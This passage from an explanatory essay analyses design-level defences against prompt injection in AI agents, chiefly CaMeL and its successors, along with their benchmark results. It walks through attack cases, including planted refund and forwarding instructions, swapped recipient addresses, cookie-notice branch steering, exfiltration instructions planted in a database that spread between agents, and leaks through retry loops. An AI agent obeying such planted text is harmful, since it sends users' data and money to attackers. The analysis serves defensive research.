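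David C also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Let P(U) be what the user may do, and P(A_i) what the author of the i-th text may do. One way to write the rule is that, after reading n texts, the agent may do only what lies in

P(U) ∩ P(A_1) ∩ … ∩ P(A_n)

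Gallo's rule for actions with several causes has the same form as the privilege-drop rule, but it counts only the texts that caused an action, and nobody can reliably identify those. The privilege-drop rule instead counts every text the model has read, which ordinary software can record.

Suppose an email assistant can search the inbox and send messages. A supplier emails to ask when a delivery should arrive, and the user tells the assistant to reply with the date from recent emails. Outsiders may send the user messages, but they may not search the inbox or write in the user's name. Once the assistant has read the supplier's email, it may not do those things either. It can still show the user a summary, because the supplier could have sent the user those words anyway. This restriction would block a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, but it would also block the reply the user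 asked for.

Careful engineering can recover some of this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday. Ordinary software could find those people by counting meetings, so the model would keep the user's privileges because it wouldn't have to read any invitations. Starting a new session would restore lost privileges, but only if the session began without the supplier's words, which the assistant needs to write the reply. Inboxes are full of messages from outsiders, so an assistant under this rule would often be unable to act.

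CaMeL avoids this problem by using two models. The model with the user's privileges never reads outside text, and the model that reads outside text has no tools.

### One request, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the "dual LLM" design that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

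1. **Planning.** A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it to that address.
2. **Fetching.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the notes and stores them as a variable. It labels them with where they came from and who may read them. The privileged model never receives their contents.
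3. **Extraction.** A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address. The program can require the second answer to have the form of an email address.
4. **Labelling.** The interpreter gives both answers the labels of the notes, because it derived them from the notes.
5. **Policy check.** Before the email tool runs, a policy examines the recipient, the document and their labels. It might require a recipient whom the user already trusts and who may read the document. If the recipient fails the test, the system can refuse or ask the user.

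Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, call the two parts of a label sources and readers. If the interpreter computes a value v from v_1 to v_n, the natural way to combine their labels is

sources(v) = sources(v_1) ∪ … ∪ sources(v_n)

readers(v) = readers(v_1) ∩ … ∩ readers(v_n)

A summary of two documents therefore has the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read the summary. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they only provide the policy with information about the data, while Hardy's capabilities grant access.

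Suppose someone with access to the notes replaces Bob's address with their own. The plan stays the same, and the quarantined model returns the false address. Willison's original design had no labels or policies, so it would have sent the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw, and Willison acknowledged it. In CaMeL, the policy can stop the email.

The labels alone can't reveal the swap, though, because Bob's real address and the false one both come from the notes and so have the same sources. The policy can tell them apart only by checking the address against something the attacker can't edit, such as the user's contacts or the list of people with access to the document. If Bob is new and appears on neither list, the system has to ask the user even when the address is real.

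CaMeL handles the planted $50 refund more simply. When the staff member asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, the privileged model writes a program that reads and summarises them. The program has no refund step, so no text in a ticket can cause a refund, even without a policy. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The agent can take only the paths set by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can determine which of those paths it takes, but can't add a new one.

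If the task is to settle the open refund tickets, the program does contain a refund, and the policy determines whether the planted refund goes through.

### What the tests found

AgentDojo, the benchmark used for several results in earlier sections, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel settings. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 combinations. The benchmark measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how often an attack succeeds.

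Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers support this for the attacks, but much less for the ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of the released code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. Without any defence, four of the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed between 73% and 89% of the same tasks. The models and set-ups differed, so the gap is only approximate. CaMeL was also a competitor to *SecureClaw*'s own system, which completed 59 of the tasks.

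Policies seem to account for much of the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on and off, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) did the same for the tasks set in the messaging service Slack:

| Tasks | Completed with policies off | Completed with policies on |
|---|---|---|
| **Banking, 16 tasks, two models** (Garby and colleagues) | 67% and 71% | 38% for both |
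| **Slack, 21 tasks, four models** (*Language-Based Agent Control*) | 62% to 81% | 19% to 29% |

Many of these tasks require the agent to pass outside data to a sensitive tool, as when a user asks it to pay a bill described in a file. A strict policy blocks the payment even if nobody has tampered with the file. In ordinary use, the agent could ask the user to approve the payment, so some of the tasks that failed would only be interrupted.

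Splitting the work between two models also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policies turned off on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. They found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to finish the program before seeing any data. Sometimes a search result showed that the task needed a step the program didn't include. In other cases, an agent asked for data from one period, received data from another, and carried on.

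The policies prevent some attacks. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without policies and none of 588 succeeded with them. In two of the five, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a separate branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any action without making the agent depart from its plan.

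The rate of 5 in 622 depends on which attacks the benchmark contains, so the policies may be more worth their burden than it suggests. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking combinations, the attack needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never include. Separating the models is enough to stop almost all of those attacks. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the rest, where the plan already includes the right tool and only the recipient or amount has to change.

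AgentDojo's attacks have also become too easy for the best models to resist, so the benchmark can't show how much CaMeL helps them. In a version for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 gave in to 1.5%, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because people who adapt their attacks have broken every frontier model in large public tests. For a strong model, CaMeL adds an assurance that doesn't depend on the model resisting the next attack.

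The extra models and programs take time and money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters.

### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues concede that users have to specify security policies and keep them up to date. Willison is nervous about any system that requires this of ordinary users. He has worked on application security for two decades and admits he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud. A company could write policies for its staff, but whoever writes them has to know what each tool does.

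Tool descriptions aren't always reliable. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that is described as writing text to a file, but whose code also reports the text's length to a service that collects usage statistics. A policy based on the description would not cover that reporting. Adam and colleagues propose analysing a tool's code automatically to find all its effects, and running the risky parts in small sandboxes that enforce the policy for each call.

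CaMeL checks a policy only when a tool is about to run, which can waste a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team whose agent must analyse an alert and then disconnect the affected computer, a step that requires approval. If the planner forgot to request approval, CaMeL would discover this only at the end. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, software that examines every possible path, to test rules such as

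AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that untrusted data has influenced. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. When a program breaks a rule, the model checker returns the path where it happens, so the planner can repair the program before any tool runs. This catches mistakes earlier, but the payment rule would still stop an agent from paying a genuine invoice.

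If a policy can't settle a case, the user has to decide, and may approve the action out of fatigue, a risk the GitHub demonstration also raised. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect checking an outgoing email to be fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader could miss stolen data that an attacker had encoded in invisible characters.

### False information inside an approved plan

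Planted text can still mislead the quarantined model. As with plan-then-execute, an attacker may be able to influence what an approved email says, and could add instructions meant for the recipient's own AI assistant. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow such an email.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many situations in advance. Its programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. One common branch closes cookie notices on websites. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and open the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker picks a path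 the plan already contains.

Policies are hard to write for these agents because the same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but found attacks that targeted each method's weaknesses. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That is a large loss, though smaller than one might expect with a planner that can't see the screen.

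### Leaks the labels miss

A program can also leak information through which of its lines run. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is below a threshold. If the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL's interpreter never labels the flag as secret. Anyone who learns the flag's value still learns whether the balance is below the threshold. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

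An outsider can't easily exploit it in CaMeL, because the planner writes the program without reading the outsider's text. The retry loop, in which CaMeL asks the planner for another program when one fails, is more troubling because it runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on secret data, so repeated attempts could reveal that data one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planner, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough.

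Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which labels also cover the retry loop. They used a proof checker to prove that untrusted data can't influence trusted results except through explicit exceptions or by causing a program not to finish. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, in which the agent writes programs in Scala and the compiler rejects unsafe ones before they run. TACIT blocked all but one of the AgentDojo attacks and completed a similar share of tasks to CaMeL. It doesn't cover timing leaks, such as when a program takes longer because a secret has a certain value.

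Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, with policies turned off: an orchestrator, an agent that read a database, and an agent that sent notifications. They asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but had planted an instruction in the database to send the information to an outside email address too. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans correctly. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the entire message as its user's request, so the notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address.

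The notification agent received the orchestrator quoting the database (O|M in the notation of Abadi and colleagues) and treated it as the orchestrator quoting the user (O|U). A policy in the notification agent might not have helped, because the outside address would have appeared to come from the user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass results along in their instructions. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, separates the instruction in each message from the data, and the next planner reads only the instruction. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered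 the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### Simpler designs and a coarser gateway

CaMeL is meant for general assistants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs, including the fixed menu and the plan-then-execute design from the first section. They count CaMeL as an example of a third design, in which the agent writes a program. The other three limit planted text in different ways:

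| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| **Map-reduce** | A separate model reads each document and gives a narrow answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| **Dual LLM** | A planner handles outside text only as variables it can't read | The contents of those variables, such as an address |
| **Context minimisation** | Software turns the user's prompt into a query and removes the prompt before the model writes its answer | The query, if the prompt itself contains the attack |

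Map-reduce works well when the agent needs only a narrow answer. In one example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A malicious file can get the model to label it an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats other files. An attacker could already do the same by sending a false invoice, so the design adds little risk. Map-reduce would be much less useful for an assistant that has to write a thoughtful reply.

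Ntousakis's SAMOS works with existing agents. It routes every tool call through a gateway. The tool's developer or the company deploying it labels each tool there by whether it reads and writes confidential or public material. The gateway keeps one label for the whole session instead of one for each value. In the GitHub demonstration, reading the public issues would mark the session as public and block the agent from the private repositories, much as the privilege-drop rule would.

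Labelling each tool takes less work than labelling each piece of data, but the labels can be too coarse. For example, GitHub's tool for reading files opens both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report which kind it has opened, or that developers could split it in two and trust the agent to pick the right one. For sessions that mix confidential and public material, Ntousakis proposes using a separate agent for the public part. This would need something like multi-CaMeL to keep outside text from passing between the two agents. The confidentiality labels, like the lethal trifecta, don't cover the planted refund.

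Google has used part of CaMeL's approach in the agent built into its Chrome browser. The agent's main planning model reads web pages, which CaMeL's planner doesn't do. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, a separate limit restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task, and the critic can veto an action but sees only metadata about it. Text planted on a page therefore can't reach the critic directly. But the critic is itself a language model making a judgement, so Chrome doesn't get the guarantee that CaMeL's fixed plan provides.

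### How close provenance comes to authenticating the initiator

CaMeL removes the need for instruction attribution, which is missing from Siu and colleagues' framework, when choosing tools. The planner has read only the user's request and trusted descriptions, so the plan can't have come from a ticket or a web page. If the login is sound, the system has good evidence that the user initiated every kind of action in the plan.

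CaMeL does not control the login. Nikolaou and colleagues state that its threat model treats the user's prompt as trusted, so an impostor like the one in the ServiceNow case would get a valid plan. A genuine user who pasted in a stranger's prompt, as an Anthropic employee did in an attack the company staged, would also get one.

The evidence is weaker for the values inside the plan. A label shows which sources may have influenced a recipient or an amount, and the policy then has to determine whether that influence is acceptable. In Randori, an agent by Garby and colleagues, the planner can make some of these decisions before any outside data arrives, by endorsing a particular outside value for a particular use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its label checks on, twice CaMeL's share with policies. Turning endorsement off lowered the scores of two other models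 from 75% to 63% and from 65% to 54%.

Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's own evaluation included a successful attack of the same kind, which Debenedetti and colleagues considered outside CaMeL's intended scope. Turning off endorsement blocked the attack, but it also prevented the agent from paying a genuine bill described in a file.

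In that case the user initiated a payment but let the file determine who would receive it. The label correctly shows the file as the source, no matter who wrote the current version. It would be more useful if it also showed who last changed the file, as verified by a login. A policy could then accept a change by the user's accountant and require confirmation for anyone else's. A company could record who changed files on its own systems, but a ticket sent through a public contact form has no verified author.
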